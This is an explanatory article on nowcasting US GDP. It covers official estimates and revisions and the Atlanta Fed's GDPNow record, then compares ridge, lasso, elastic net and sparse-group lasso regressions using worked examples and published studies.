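# Nowcasting economic output with machine learning: how penalised regression, dimensionality reduction, random forests and neural networks compare

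## Estimating this quarter's output before the official figure

In economics, nowcasting means estimating the state of the economy in a quarter that is still running, or has just ended, before the statistical office publishes its figure. The usual target is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces, which comes out only once a quarter and weeks after the quarter ends. Nowcasters work from indicators such as industrial production, retail sales or business surveys, which come out before GDP and move with it.

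Forecasters long estimated the current quarter's output with a few small regressions and a good deal of judgement. They now also use machine learning methods: regressions that penalise large coefficients, techniques that compress many indicators into a few, random forests and neural networks. All of these methods face the same data problems. There are many indicators but not much history, and statistical agencies keep revising the output figure after publishing it.

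### The official figure and its revisions

The best-known way to compute GDP is to add up spending. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US figures, gives the formula as C + I + G + X − M, or consumer spending plus investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. The formula subtracts imports because the other items include goods made abroad.

BEA's *Quick Guide* (2020) explains that the headline growth rate is seasonally adjusted and annualised unless a release states otherwise, and that "real" means BEA has taken out inflation. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) calculates the annual rate as 400 times the change in the natural logarithm of GDP from one quarter to the next, and puts the average since 1947 at 3.1%. The factor of four matters when comparing studies, because an error of one point on the annual scale is about a quarter of a point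 on the quarterly one. For example, growth at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026 was growth of only 0.8% over the quarter.

BEA publishes three estimates of GDP for each quarter, roughly one, two and three months after it ends, and revises several years of figures every autumn. According to BEA's *Spotlight on GDP Estimates*, the second estimate uses fuller data and relies less on projections than the first. The first estimate is therefore partly a nowcast.

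The revisions can be large. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on 29 October, put growth at 3.4%. Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3%, mostly because investment and consumer spending had been stronger than BEA first estimated. BEA revised growth for the last quarter of 2025 down, from an initial 1.4% to 0.5% by July, as reported by Halaschak (2026) in *Economy expanded at 1.5% rate in second quarter of 2026*, and to 0.2% after the autumn update, as reported by Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. These three estimates come from different vintages, the term economists use for a dataset exactly as it stood on a given date.

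Official figures are sometimes delayed. BEA cancelled its advance estimate for the third quarter of 2025 and published its first figure on 23 December, twelve weeks after the quarter had ended (CME Group, 2025).

The delay affects central banks most, because they set interest rates on their own schedule. Officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, project GDP growth and three other variables at every other meeting of its rate-setting committee. The Fed's staff have long estimated GDP ahead of each release by copying BEA's procedures, and economists have found these estimates more accurate than those from simple statistical models. Finance ministries need early estimates to plan tax revenue, companies to plan production, and traders to take positions before the release.

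### GDPNow and the first quarter of 2026

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta publishes a nowcast of US GDP. According to its *GDPNow* (2026) page, the model splits GDP into 13 subcomponents and relates each to the monthly source data that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses to estimate it. The model fills in missing months with statistical forecasts, then adds up the subcomponents. The staff don't adjust the result by hand, and they don't change the code between a quarter's first estimate and BEA's official figure. For each quarter, they update the nowcast six or seven times a month over about 90 days.

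The Atlanta Fed's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries* (2026) give a reason for every move. For the first quarter of 2026 the main steps were these, all at annual rates:

| Date | Nowcast | What moved it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 3.1% | First estimate for the quarter |
| 6 March | 2.1% | Growth of consumer spending down from 2.8% to 1.8%, of investment from 7.9% to 6.8% |
| 12 March | 2.7% | Growth of investment up from 6.8% to 8.9% |
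| 19 March | 2.3% | Growth of investment down from 8.6% to 6.2% |
| 23 March | 2.0% | Construction report: growth of private fixed investment down from 3.1% to 1.2% |
| 2 April | 1.6% | Trade report: contribution of net exports down from −0.23 to −0.76 points |
| 7 April | 1.3% | Growth of investment down from 6.6% to 5.5% |
| 29 April | 1.2% | Last estimate: higher investment, offset by lower net exports |

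BEA published its first figure, 2.0%, on 30 April. GDPNow's estimate had also been 2.0% on 23 March, but five more weeks of data moved it 0.8 points away. More data improve a nowcast on average, but not every time, and the Atlanta Fed warns that the error can still be substantial just before the release. A quarter earlier, the last nowcast was 3.0% and the first official figure was 1.4%.

The Atlanta Fed's (2026) last nowcast for the third quarter of 2026 looks successful by comparison, at 3.3% against a first official figure of 3.4%. That figure was later revised to 4.3%, which raised the error from 0.1 percentage points to 1.0. YCharts' *GDP Nowcast* (2026) lists the 26 August nowcast as 4.61%, which was closer to the revised figure than the last nowcast was. Anyone who scores a nowcast therefore has to choose between the first release, which markets and committees react to on the day,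 and a later revision, which is nearer to what the economy did. Both choices are defensible, and a model can do well against one and badly against the other.

Different models also produce different nowcasts at the same time. In August 2026, Econbrowser's *Monthly GDP Flat Since March* listed nowcasts of 4.0% from the Atlanta Fed, 2.4% from the St. Louis Fed, and 2.3% from both S&P and Goldman Sachs. These forecasters had largely the same public statistics, so most of the 1.7-point gap must come from how they turned those statistics into an estimate.

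### Monthly data for a quarterly target

Indicators do not arrive together. On the usual US timetable, a forecaster who sits down on 20 March to nowcast the first quarter finds something like this:

| Indicator | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly claims for unemployment benefit | out | out | two weeks |
| Survey of manufacturers | out | out | – |
| Retail sales | out | out | – |
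| International trade | out | – | – |
| Construction spending | out | – | – |

Economists call the uneven right-hand side of such a table, where the latest months have gaps, the ragged edge. The gaps change with every data release, so a model that works in the last week of a quarter may lack the data it needs in the fourth week. Deleting every month with a gap would discard the newest information, which nowcasting is meant to use.

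The forecaster must also fit monthly data into a quarterly regression. The simplest way is to average the three months and regress GDP growth on the average. A bridge equation does the same after forecasting any missing months. Suppose retail sales grew by 0.4% in January and 0.2% in February, and a small monthly model forecasts 0.3% for March. The average is 0.3%. If a regression on past quarters estimates quarterly GDP growth as the average plus 0.2 percentage points, the nowcast is 0.5%. If the March figure turns out to be −0.3%, the average falls to 0.1% and the nowcast to 0.3%.

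Equal weights are not quite right for growth rates, though, because quarterly growth compares the average level of three months with the average level of the previous three. A rise in January lifts all three months of the first quarter, while a rise in March lifts only March. The approximate weights on monthly growth, from March back to November, are 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3. A missing March figure therefore matters less than equal weights would imply, and growth in the previous December still affects the first-quarter estimate.

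Mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) estimates the weights from the data:

y = α + β (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ) + ε

Here y is quarterly GDP growth, x₁ is the latest available month of the indicator, x₂ is the month before it, and so on; ε is the part of growth that the indicator does not explain. The weights w sum to one and follow a smooth curve whose shape depends on one or two parameters. An equation with twelve months of an indicator therefore needs only three or four coefficients, instead of the thirteen it would need with separate weights. Since a quarter has only three months, forecasters often drop the curve and give each month its own coefficient, a version called unrestricted MIDAS. This version suits machine-learning methods because each month of each indicator becomes a column in an ordinary table, though it triples the number of columns.

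### Too many indicators, too few quarters

Forty monthly indicators with three months each make 120 columns, while 25 years of quarterly GDP make only 100 rows. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors over past quarters. With more coefficients than quarters, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly, so least squares gives no unique answer. With just enough quarters it gives a single answer, which can be more misleading because it looks reliable.

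Take three invented quarters and two indicators that mostly move together:

| Quarter | Survey | Production | GDP growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Least squares has three coefficients to set, counting the constant, and three quarters to match. It matches them exactly with

growth = 0.5 − 0.8 × survey + 1.0 × production.

In quarter 4 the survey stands at 2.0 and production at 1.5, the strongest readings yet for both, but the nowcast is 0.5 − 1.6 + 1.5 = 0.4%, the weakest growth yet. If the statistical office then revises growth in quarter 3 from 0.7% to 0.6%, the exact fit becomes growth = 0.5 + 0.2 × survey, and the nowcast rises to 0.9%. A revision of 0.1 points to one past quarter has therefore moved the nowcast by 0.5 points. BEA's revision to the third quarter of 2026 was about twice as large as that 0.1-point revision,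 at a quarterly rate.

The two indicators are so similar that only their small difference in quarter 3 allows their coefficients to be estimated separately, and least squares treats that difference as if it contained no noise. This is overfitting, where the model fits chance variation that will not recur along with any regular pattern in the past data.

More history helps, but only in proportion to the number of coefficients. Write n for the number of quarters, k for the number of indicators and σ² for the variance of the part of growth that the indicators cannot explain. If the indicators follow a normal distribution, the quarters are independent and the linear model is correct, the expected squared error is σ²(n − k − 1)/n on the quarters used for fitting and σ²(n + 1)(n − 2)/[n(n − k − 2)] on a new one. For 100 quarters, in units of σ²:

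| Indicators | Error on past quarters | Error on a new quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 2.06 |
| 90 | 0.09 | 12.4 |
| 95 | 0.04 | 33.0 |

The fit to past quarters improves with each row of the table, but the nowcast becomes much less accurate. This would happen even if all 95 indicators belonged in the equation, because 100 quarters are too few to estimate their coefficients accurately.

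The way out is to accept coefficients that are wrong on purpose. Expected squared error on a new quarter splits into parts:

expected squared error = σ² + bias² + variance

Bias is a method's average error over all the histories it might have had to fit. Variance measures how much its nowcast changes from one such history to another. No method can reduce σ². In the setting above, least squares has no bias, but its variance grows without limit as k approaches n. If its nowcasts have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, this adds 0.36 to the expected squared error. A cruder method that runs 0.2 points too low on average but has a standard deviation of only 0.3 adds 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Penalties, compression and averaging many decision trees are all ways of accepting some bias to reduce variance, and the right amount of bias depends on the country, the indicators and the length of the history.

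### Testing a model on the past

A model can fit past quarters well and still nowcast badly, so forecasters test models on quarters that weren't used to fit them. The standard design is the expanding window. Forecasters fit the model on, for example, data from 2000 to 2014, nowcast the first quarter of 2015, and record the error. They then add that quarter to the data, refit the model, and nowcast the next one. Repeating this through the third quarter of 2026 yields 47 errors, each from a model fitted only to earlier quarters.

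The test is useful only if the model also had no other information that a forecaster would have lacked at the time. Using such information in a test is called look-ahead, and it can happen in routine steps. For example, a researcher might scale each indicator by its average over the whole sample, including the 2020 crash, or try several penalty strengths and keep the one with the best test results. Choosing indicators because they are known to have worked is the same mistake, and it is much harder to spot.

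The strictest test is a real-time test, which uses the vintage of the data available on each past date, including gaps and errors that were corrected later. Many countries have no complete archive of vintages, so researchers often use a pseudo-real-time test, which follows the original publication dates but uses today's revised numbers. For example, a pseudo-real-time test for 20 March 2015 leaves out the February 2015 trade figure, which had not yet been published, but uses the revised figure for January. Using revised data tends to make every model look more accurate, though a model that relies on heavily revised series gains more than one that relies on surveys, which statisticians hardly revise.

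A live record is better evidence than either because its nowcasts were made before the outcome was known, so they could not have used later information. According to Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, the Atlanta Fed has stored GDPNow's real-time forecasts since August 2011 and posted them online since July 2014. The public record covers about 50 quarters, which is long for a nowcasting model but still a small sample for statistical purposes.

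### Measuring the error

In this invented example, two models nowcast growth over the same four quarters, and output crashes in the third. Growth is a quarterly rate in per cent, and the error is the actual figure minus the nowcast.

| Quarter | Actual | Model A | Error of A | Model B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
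| 3 | −2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is the average of the squared errors. For model A it is (0.01 + 0.04 + 4.00 + 0.01)/4 = 1.015. Its square root, the RMSFE, is 1.01 and is back in percentage points of growth. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, which for model A is (0.1 + 0.2 + 2.0 + 0.1)/4 = 0.60. Model B has an MSFE of 0.68, an RMSFE of 0.83 and a mean absolute error of 0.68.

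B has the lower RMSFE, although A has the lower mean absolute error and was closer in three quarters out of four. Squaring the errors makes the crash quarter account for more than 98% of A's total squared error. Without that quarter, A's RMSFE would be 0.14 and B's 0.40. Most published comparisons rank models by RMSFE, and many of their test periods include 2008 or 2020, so a ranking may depend on one or two quarters. Whether that is a fault depends on the user. A central bank may well prefer the model that predicted at least some of the crash.

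An RMSFE is hard to interpret by itself, because growth is easier to nowcast in some countries and decades than in others. Researchers therefore divide it by the RMSFE of a benchmark, and a ratio below 1 means that the model was more accurate. The crudest benchmark is a random walk, which here repeats the last quarter's growth. (Some studies apply the term to the level of GDP, which makes the forecast either zero growth or the average growth rate.) If growth before the four invented quarters was 0.5%, the random walk's errors are 0.1, −0.2, −2.4 and 2.8, and its RMSFE is 1.85. Model A's ratio is 0.55, but its errors in the two quarters before the crash were identical to the random walk's. Its whole advantage comes from the crash and the rebound, where the random walk has large errors because it first repeats the growth from before the crash and then repeats the crash.

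An autoregression is harder to beat. It also uses only past growth, but estimates how much of it carries over, for example growth = 0.4 + 0.3 × last quarter's growth. After a fall of 2.0% this gives −0.2%, so the error in quarter 4 is 1.0, compared with 2.8 for the random walk. The same model can therefore look much better in a paper that divides its error by a random walk's than in one that divides it by an autoregression's. A dynamic factor model, in which a few unobserved, slowly moving factors drive GDP and all the indicators, is harder still to beat, and many central banks already run one. With any of these benchmarks, a ratio a little below 1 over a few dozen quarters may be luck, and judging that requires a formal test.

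Even a random-walk forecast, which repeats the previous quarter's growth rate, depends on which vintage of the data it uses. For the first quarter of 2026, repeating the first published figure for the previous quarter, 1.4%, would have missed BEA's first estimate by 0.6 percentage points, less than GDPNow's 0.8. Repeating the revised figure, 0.5%, would have missed it by 1.5 points.

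## Penalised regression: ridge, lasso and elastic net

Penalised regression, like least squares, is a linear regression that estimates growth as a constant plus a weighted sum of the indicators. Instead of minimising only the squared error on past quarters, it minimises that error plus a penalty that rises with the size of the weights, or coefficients. It therefore chooses a larger coefficient only if doing so reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

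The three common versions differ in how they measure size. Write MSE for the mean squared error on the past quarters, β₁ to βₖ for the coefficients of the k indicators, and λ₁ and λ₂ for the strengths of two penalties. Each method picks the coefficients that minimise its own sum:

- Ridge: ½ MSE + ½ λ₂ (β₁² + β₂² + … + βₖ²)
- Lasso: ½ MSE + λ₁ (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₖ|)
- Elastic net: ½ MSE + λ₁ (|β₁| + … + |βₖ|) + ½ λ₂ (β₁² + … + βₖ²)

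Hoerl and Kennard introduced ridge in 1970, Tibshirani the lasso in 1996, and Zou and Hastie the elastic net in 2005. The elastic net includes the other two as special cases, since λ₁ = 0 gives ridge and λ₂ = 0 gives the lasso. The factors of ½ are there only to simplify the algebra. Papers scale λ in different ways, so a penalty of 0.5 in one is not comparable with 0.5 in another.

Forecasters do not penalise the constant. They first standardise each indicator by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the quarters used for fitting. Without standardisation, the penalty would depend on the indicator's units. For example, measuring retail sales in billions instead of millions would multiply both the coefficient and its lasso penalty by a thousand.

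### What each penalty does to a coefficient

If the standardised indicators are uncorrelated, the problem splits into a separate one for each indicator. Let b be the coefficient that least squares would give. Changing it to β raises the MSE by (β − b)², so for each coefficient ridge minimises

½ (β − b)² + ½ λ₂β².

The derivative is (β − b) + λ₂β. Setting it to zero gives β = b/(1 + λ₂), so ridge divides every coefficient by the same number.

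The lasso minimises ½ (β − b)² + λ₁|β|. When b and β are positive, the derivative is β − b + λ₁, which is zero at β = b − λ₁. If b is smaller than λ₁, the best coefficient is exactly zero, because the first small step away from zero improves the fit at a rate of b but adds to the penalty at a rate of λ₁. Negative coefficients work the same way with the signs reversed. The lasso therefore moves every coefficient towards zero by the constant λ₁, and sets to zero any smaller than λ₁ in absolute value. The elastic net subtracts λ₁ and then divides by 1 + λ₂.

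For three least-squares coefficients, with λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.5, the results are:

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ridge | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Lasso | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Elastic net | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0 |

In this example, ridge shrinks every coefficient by a third, while the lasso shrinks the largest by a quarter and the middle one by two thirds, and sets the smallest to zero. The lasso works better if the large coefficients reflect real effects and the small ones are noise, but it discards a lot of information if there are a hundred small coefficients that also reflect real effects.

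### When indicators move together

Macroeconomic indicators are hardly ever uncorrelated. In the earlier invented example of a survey and industrial production, a revision of 0.1 points to one past quarter moved the least-squares nowcast from 0.4% to 0.9%. The penalised methods give the following on the same data, with λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 0.5 (the coefficients are in the indicators' original units):

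| Method | Survey, before → after the revision | Production, before → after | Nowcast (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.80 → 0.20 | 1.00 → 0 | 0.40 → 0.90 |
| Ridge | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.83 → 0.80 |
| Lasso | 0 → 0.15 | 0.16 → 0 | 0.79 → 0.83 |
| Elastic net | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.78 → 0.75 |

All three penalties stabilise the nowcast, which the revision now moves by 0.03 or 0.04 points instead of 0.5. But the lasso swaps one indicator for the other, so a forecaster using it would have told a committee before the revision that production was driving the nowcast, and afterwards that the survey was.

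Suppose a model includes two exact copies of one indicator, and their coefficients sum to 0.6. Only the sum affects the fit. The lasso penalty is proportional to 0.6 whether the split is 0.6 and 0 or 0.3 and 0.3. With near-copies, chance variation in the sample usually leads the lasso to give one indicator nearly all the weight. The ridge penalty is proportional to 0.36 for the first split and 0.18 for the second, so ridge shares the weight equally. The elastic net's squared term also favours sharing, while its absolute term can still remove the whole group if it adds little. *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting*, a review of the field (Attolico, 2025), recommends the elastic net when indicators come in highly correlated groups, which make a pure lasso unstable.

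Ridge also suits macroeconomic data because it shrinks the effect of movements that many indicators share, such as a recession, much less than the effect of movements peculiar to one series. If m indicators are identical, ridge divides their combined coefficient by 1 + λ₂/m instead of 1 + λ₂. With λ₂ = 0.5, it reduces the coefficient of a single indicator by a third, but the combined coefficient of ten identical ones by only about 5%. This pattern of shrinkage makes ridge closely related to principal component regression.

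The lasso's choice between two nearly identical indicators hardly matters in calm quarters, but it can matter a great deal in a crisis, when indicators that used to move together diverge. Suppose growth has been 0.6 points lower when both indicators fell by one standard deviation, and the lasso has put all of that weight on the survey. Firms in the survey report whether output fell, not by how much, so the survey cannot go much lower once nearly every firm reports a fall. In a severe slump it might fall by two standard deviations while production falls by four. The lasso then lowers its growth estimate by 1.2 points. Ridge, with a weight of 0.3 on each indicator, lowers its estimate by 1.8, and production alone would have lowered it by 2.4. The lasso would have beaten ridge if it had kept production, but nothing in the calm quarters indicated which indicator to keep. By spreading the weight,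 ridge avoids the larger error from keeping the survey, though it is less accurate than production alone would have been.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The penalty is a hyperparameter, a setting that the forecaster has to choose before fitting the model. Forecasters usually choose it by cross-validation. They hold back some quarters, fit the model to the others with each candidate penalty, and keep the penalty that gives the smallest error on the quarters held back. The error on the quarters used for fitting cannot guide the choice, because it is always smallest with no penalty.

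Standard software picks the held-back quarters at random, which is a mistake with time series. If the first quarter of 2009 is held back while the quarters on either side stay in, the model has been fitted to the same recession it is meant to predict, and too weak a penalty will look good. Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2020), in *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting*, hold back blocks of adjacent quarters. They split 60 quarters of history into five blocks of twelve, so only the quarters at the edges of each block have close neighbours in the data used for fitting.

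Walk-forward validation is stricter because it runs an expanding-window test using only the data available at the time. For example, to nowcast the first quarter of 2015 from data that start in 2000, a forecaster tests each candidate penalty in this way on the 20 quarters from 2010 to 2014, picks the one with the lowest MSFE, refits the model on all 60 quarters, and then makes the nowcast. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025), a thesis on nowcasting Singapore's GDP, uses walk-forward validation with Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new setting to test based on the errors of those already tried.

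Blocked cross-validation makes fuller use of a short history because it tests the model on every quarter once. Walk-forward validation is closer to how the forecaster will use the model, but it chooses the penalty from few forecast errors, so a single economic crash can determine the choice. A penalty that suits 2009 may be too weak or too strong for the next ten years.

### Few indicators or many?

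Economists call a predictive model sparse if only a few indicators have nonzero coefficients, and dense if most of them matter a little. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) explains that for the lasso it is often enough if a few indicators matter a lot and the rest have very little explanatory power, even if their coefficients are not exactly zero, but calls even this a very strong assumption.

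Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tried to estimate from the data how sparse the model should be. In their model, each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − q. Otherwise it comes from a normal distribution around zero, whose variance determines how strongly the model shrinks the coefficients it includes. A low q means a sparse model, and q = 1 is a form of ridge. Before looking at the data, they gave every value of q the same probability, then calculated which values the data supported.

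Giannone and colleagues used six datasets from economics and finance. The one closest to nowcasting covers monthly growth in US industrial production, with 130 lagged indicators over 659 months from 1960 to 2014. The data favoured a q of about 0.23, or roughly 30 indicators, but did not identify which 30. Many different sets did about equally well, and every indicator appeared in at least one of them. Only one of the six datasets, on crime rates in US states, clearly supported a small model with an identifiable predictor. Giannone and colleagues call the belief that a few identifiable indicators suffice an "illusion of sparsity".

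They also tested the forecasts. For industrial production, they fitted the model on data from the 1960s, predicted the months of 1970, added that year to the data, and repeated this 45 times. Averaging over all possible models, weighted by how well the data supported each, generally predicted better than averaging only over models limited to five or ten indicators. Picking a single small model, by the lasso or another method, was usually worse still. The advantage of including larger models did not hold for predicting crime. If GDP behaves like industrial production, ridge or an average of many models should beat the lasso, and the indicators the lasso chooses should keep changing.

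The argument depends on the assumption that the non-zero coefficients follow a normal distribution. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, a reply to an earlier draft, Fava and Lopes (2020) argue that this assumption alone produces much of the density. A normal distribution puts a lot of probability near zero, and giving an indicator a coefficient near zero fits the data about as well as leaving it out. The model therefore includes many indicators that have almost no effect.

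In their simplest check, Fava and Lopes added two columns of random numbers to each of five datasets. The model included these columns 12% and 21% of the time in the industrial production data, which is tolerable. It included them about 55% of the time in data on the long-run growth of 90 countries, and 71% and 48% of the time in data on US stock returns. Fava and Lopes then replaced the normal distribution with one with fatter tails, which made a few large coefficients more plausible. Only 7 of the 130 industrial production indicators now had a better than even chance of inclusion, but the pattern in the growth data stayed much the same.

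Fava and Lopes say that their results do not contradict the original conclusion, but show that the method is not robust enough to establish it. They drew only one set of random columns for each dataset, and their experiments measure how often the model includes an indicator, not how well it forecasts. By their account, seven well-chosen indicators might still be enough to nowcast output, and a lasso might find them, but the forecast tests are evidence against this. The question also matters less to a nowcaster than to someone who wants to explain growth, because whether one indicator has a coefficient of 0.01 or zero makes no practical difference to the nowcast unless there are a hundred like it.

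### Weak signals

The lasso can fail even when the true model is sparse, so counting indicators may be the wrong approach. Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, consider how strong the indicators are instead. They call signals weak when even the best possible forecast is barely more accurate than always predicting zero. They show that when signals are weak, ridge with a suitable penalty still beats the zero forecast, but the lasso doesn't at any penalty. The lasso does best when its penalty is large enough to remove every indicator.

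An invented case shows how this comes about. Take 100 uncorrelated, standardised indicators, and suppose that least squares estimates each coefficient with a standard error of 0.1. In one economy every true coefficient is 0.05 or −0.05. In the other, four are 0.25 in size and 96 are zero. The indicators have the same total explanatory power in both. Each method adds the following to the expected squared error, with the best possible penalty for each economy:

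| Method | 100 small coefficients | 4 large coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all indicators | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ridge | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lasso | 0.247 | 0.15 |

The best ridge penalty here multiplies every estimate by 0.2. This cuts the variance of each from 0.01 to 0.0004 but also removes four fifths of the true coefficient, and the lower variance outweighs the added bias in both economies. The lasso has to separate real coefficients from noise by their size. It can do this fairly well with four large coefficients but not with a hundred small ones, because an estimate of 0.2 is then mostly noise. A low threshold keeps such estimates, and a high one removes nearly everything. Shen and Xiu attribute the lasso's failure mainly to the irrelevant indicators it includes rather than the relevant ones it misses.

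Actual lasso penalties can be high enough for this to matter. In their simulations, Giannone and colleagues set the penalty with a formula from the statistical literature, λ₁ = 1.1 × z × σ/√n, where n is the number of observations, σ is the standard deviation of the part of the target that the indicators cannot explain, and z is a value from the normal distribution that rises with the number of indicators. For 120 indicators, 100 quarters and a σ of 0.6 percentage points, z is about 3.5 and the penalty is 0.23. If the indicators were uncorrelated, the lasso would drop any whose typical movement is associated with a change in quarterly growth of less than 0.23 percentage points, which is a large effect for a single series.

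For weak, uncorrelated signals, the theory implies that ridge removes a share of squared error of roughly (n/k) × (R²)², where R² is the share of the variation that the indicators would explain if their coefficients were known. If that share were 20% of the variation in a benchmark's errors, ridge with k = 120 indicators and n = 100 quarters would cut the MSFE by about 3%, giving an RMSFE ratio of 0.98.

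This conclusion does not always hold when few indicators matter. In simulations where 20% of the indicators mattered and together explained 5% of the variation, Shen and Xiu found that ridge usually beat the zero forecast, while the lasso typically only matched it. When just 2% of the indicators mattered but still explained 5% of the variation, the lasso did better than ridge. When the indicators explained only 2% of the variation, neither method typically beat the zero forecast. *The Risk of Machine Learning* (2017) reaches a compatible result without assuming that signals are weak. It finds that ridge does best when no true coefficient is zero and becomes less competitive as the share of zeros rises, while the lasso is seldom far from the best.

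Shen and Xiu's proof also assumes that the indicators are normally distributed and not too strongly correlated. GDP indicators violate the second assumption because the business cycle, a strong signal, moves most of them together. To get round this, Shen and Xiu suggest keeping the strong predictors in an unpenalised benchmark and applying ridge to the rest. For GDP, the benchmark might contain last quarter's growth and one broad survey. In theory, adding a hundred further indicators would then improve the nowcast a little with ridge and not at all with the lasso. Whether signals count as weak depends on the benchmark. Shen and Xiu found weak signals in four of their six datasets when the benchmark was only a constant, and in all six, including US industrial production, when they used benchmarks suggested by economic theory.

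One of those datasets, with 74 yearly observations of US stock returns and 16 indicators, is about as short as a GDP series. Shen and Xiu report that ridge lowered the squared error by 0.8% relative to the zero forecast, while the lasso raised it by 12% and least squares by 81%. Stock returns are much harder to predict than GDP, so the ranking of the methods may carry over to GDP better than the sizes of the differences.

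### Sparse in which variables?

A model can be sparse in one set of variables and dense in another. Suppose growth depends on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, with a coefficient of 0.5. The model needs one coefficient if a forecaster enters the gap, and two, 0.5 and −0.5, if they enter the rates separately. Least squares gives the same nowcast either way, but the lasso generally doesn't, because it penalises different coefficients in each case.

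Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measured how much such choices matter in three published studies that used lasso-based methods. One of the studies estimated how far the deaths of white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South. Its data contained redundant columns, some of which had to be dropped. The lasso-based estimate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending on which ones the researchers dropped, while the least-squares estimate stayed at 0.12. Kolesár and colleagues also built two tests of whether a sparse model fits the data, which tended to reject sparsity in all three studies.

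These are estimates of cause and effect, where the goal is to measure a single coefficient. A nowcast can be stable even when its coefficients are not, as the survey and production example showed. Their advice to go back to least squares is of little use to a nowcaster with more columns than quarters, a case they exempt. Ridge estimates can also change when a forecaster replaces two rates with one rate and a gap. A nowcaster should still choose the form of the columns deliberately, and monthly data offer an obvious way to do so.

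### The sparse-group lasso

A year of monthly retail sales gives twelve related columns. An ordinary lasso treats them as unrelated indicators, so it may keep March and August but drop the months between. Babii and colleagues changed both the columns and the penalty to prevent this.

They first replace the twelve months of each indicator with four columns. As in other MIDAS regressions, the weights on the months have to follow a smooth curve, which here is a sum of four fixed shapes: a constant, a slope, a bend and an S-shaped curve. The regression estimates how much of each shape to use. Their 34 macroeconomic series then need 136 coefficients instead of 408. This is still more than the 60 quarters of history, so a penalty remains necessary:

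λ [α × (sum of |β| over all coefficients) + (1 − α) × (sum of ‖β‖ over all groups)]

A group is the set of columns that belong to one indicator, and ‖β‖ is the square root of the sum of the group's squared coefficients. Because of the square root, the part of the penalty with ‖β‖ acts like a lasso on whole groups and can set all of a group's coefficients to zero. The first part can remove single columns from the groups that remain. The method is the ordinary lasso when α = 1, and it only keeps or drops whole indicators when α = 0.

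Suppose λ = 0.2, α = 0.5 and the columns are uncorrelated. An indicator has least-squares coefficients of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on three columns. The first part of the penalty subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving 0.2, 0.1 and 0, whose length ‖β‖ is 0.22. The second part reduces that length by 0.1, which scales the coefficients down to 0.11, 0.06 and 0. For a weaker indicator with coefficients of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.05, the first part leaves 0.05, 0.02 and 0. Their length is 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 the second part subtracts, so the whole indicator drops out.

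Babii and colleagues tested the method on US GDP from the first quarter of 2002 to the second quarter of 2017, using real-time vintages of the macroeconomic data. They nowcast the first official estimate at an annual rate, refitting the model each quarter on the latest 60 quarters. The benchmark was an autoregression, which had an RMSFE of 2.06 points. They also compared their nowcasts with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which used a dynamic factor model with nearly the same series.

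On the 34 macroeconomic series, the sparse-group lasso had an RMSFE ratio of 0.74 two months before the end of the quarter, against 0.95 for the New York Fed. The gap is about 0.4 points of annualised growth and is statistically significant. The sparse-group lasso was better mainly when data were scarce. By the end of the quarter, when most of the data were out, the two were about equally accurate, with ratios of 0.70 and 0.71.

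The researchers then added 8 financial series and 76 series that measure how much attention the *Wall Street Journal* gave to various topics, and ran the ordinary penalised regressions on the same 118 series. The RMSFE ratios were:

| Method | Two months before quarter's end | One month before | At quarter's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-group lasso | 0.779 | 0.672 | 0.696 |
| Ridge | 0.918 | 0.940 | 0.939 |
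| Elastic net | 0.907 | 0.990 | 0.947 |
| Lasso | 0.996 | 1.044 | 1.014 |
| New York Fed | 0.946 | 0.805 | 0.707 |

Ridge beat the ordinary lasso at every horizon, by 0.08 to 0.10. The lasso could draw on 118 series but did no better than an autoregression that used none of them. Shen and Xiu's theory predicts this pattern for weak signals, but the pattern also fits Giannone and colleagues' case for dense models, so we cannot use the table to choose between them. The results are evidence against the idea that an ordinary lasso will find the few indicators that matter for GDP.

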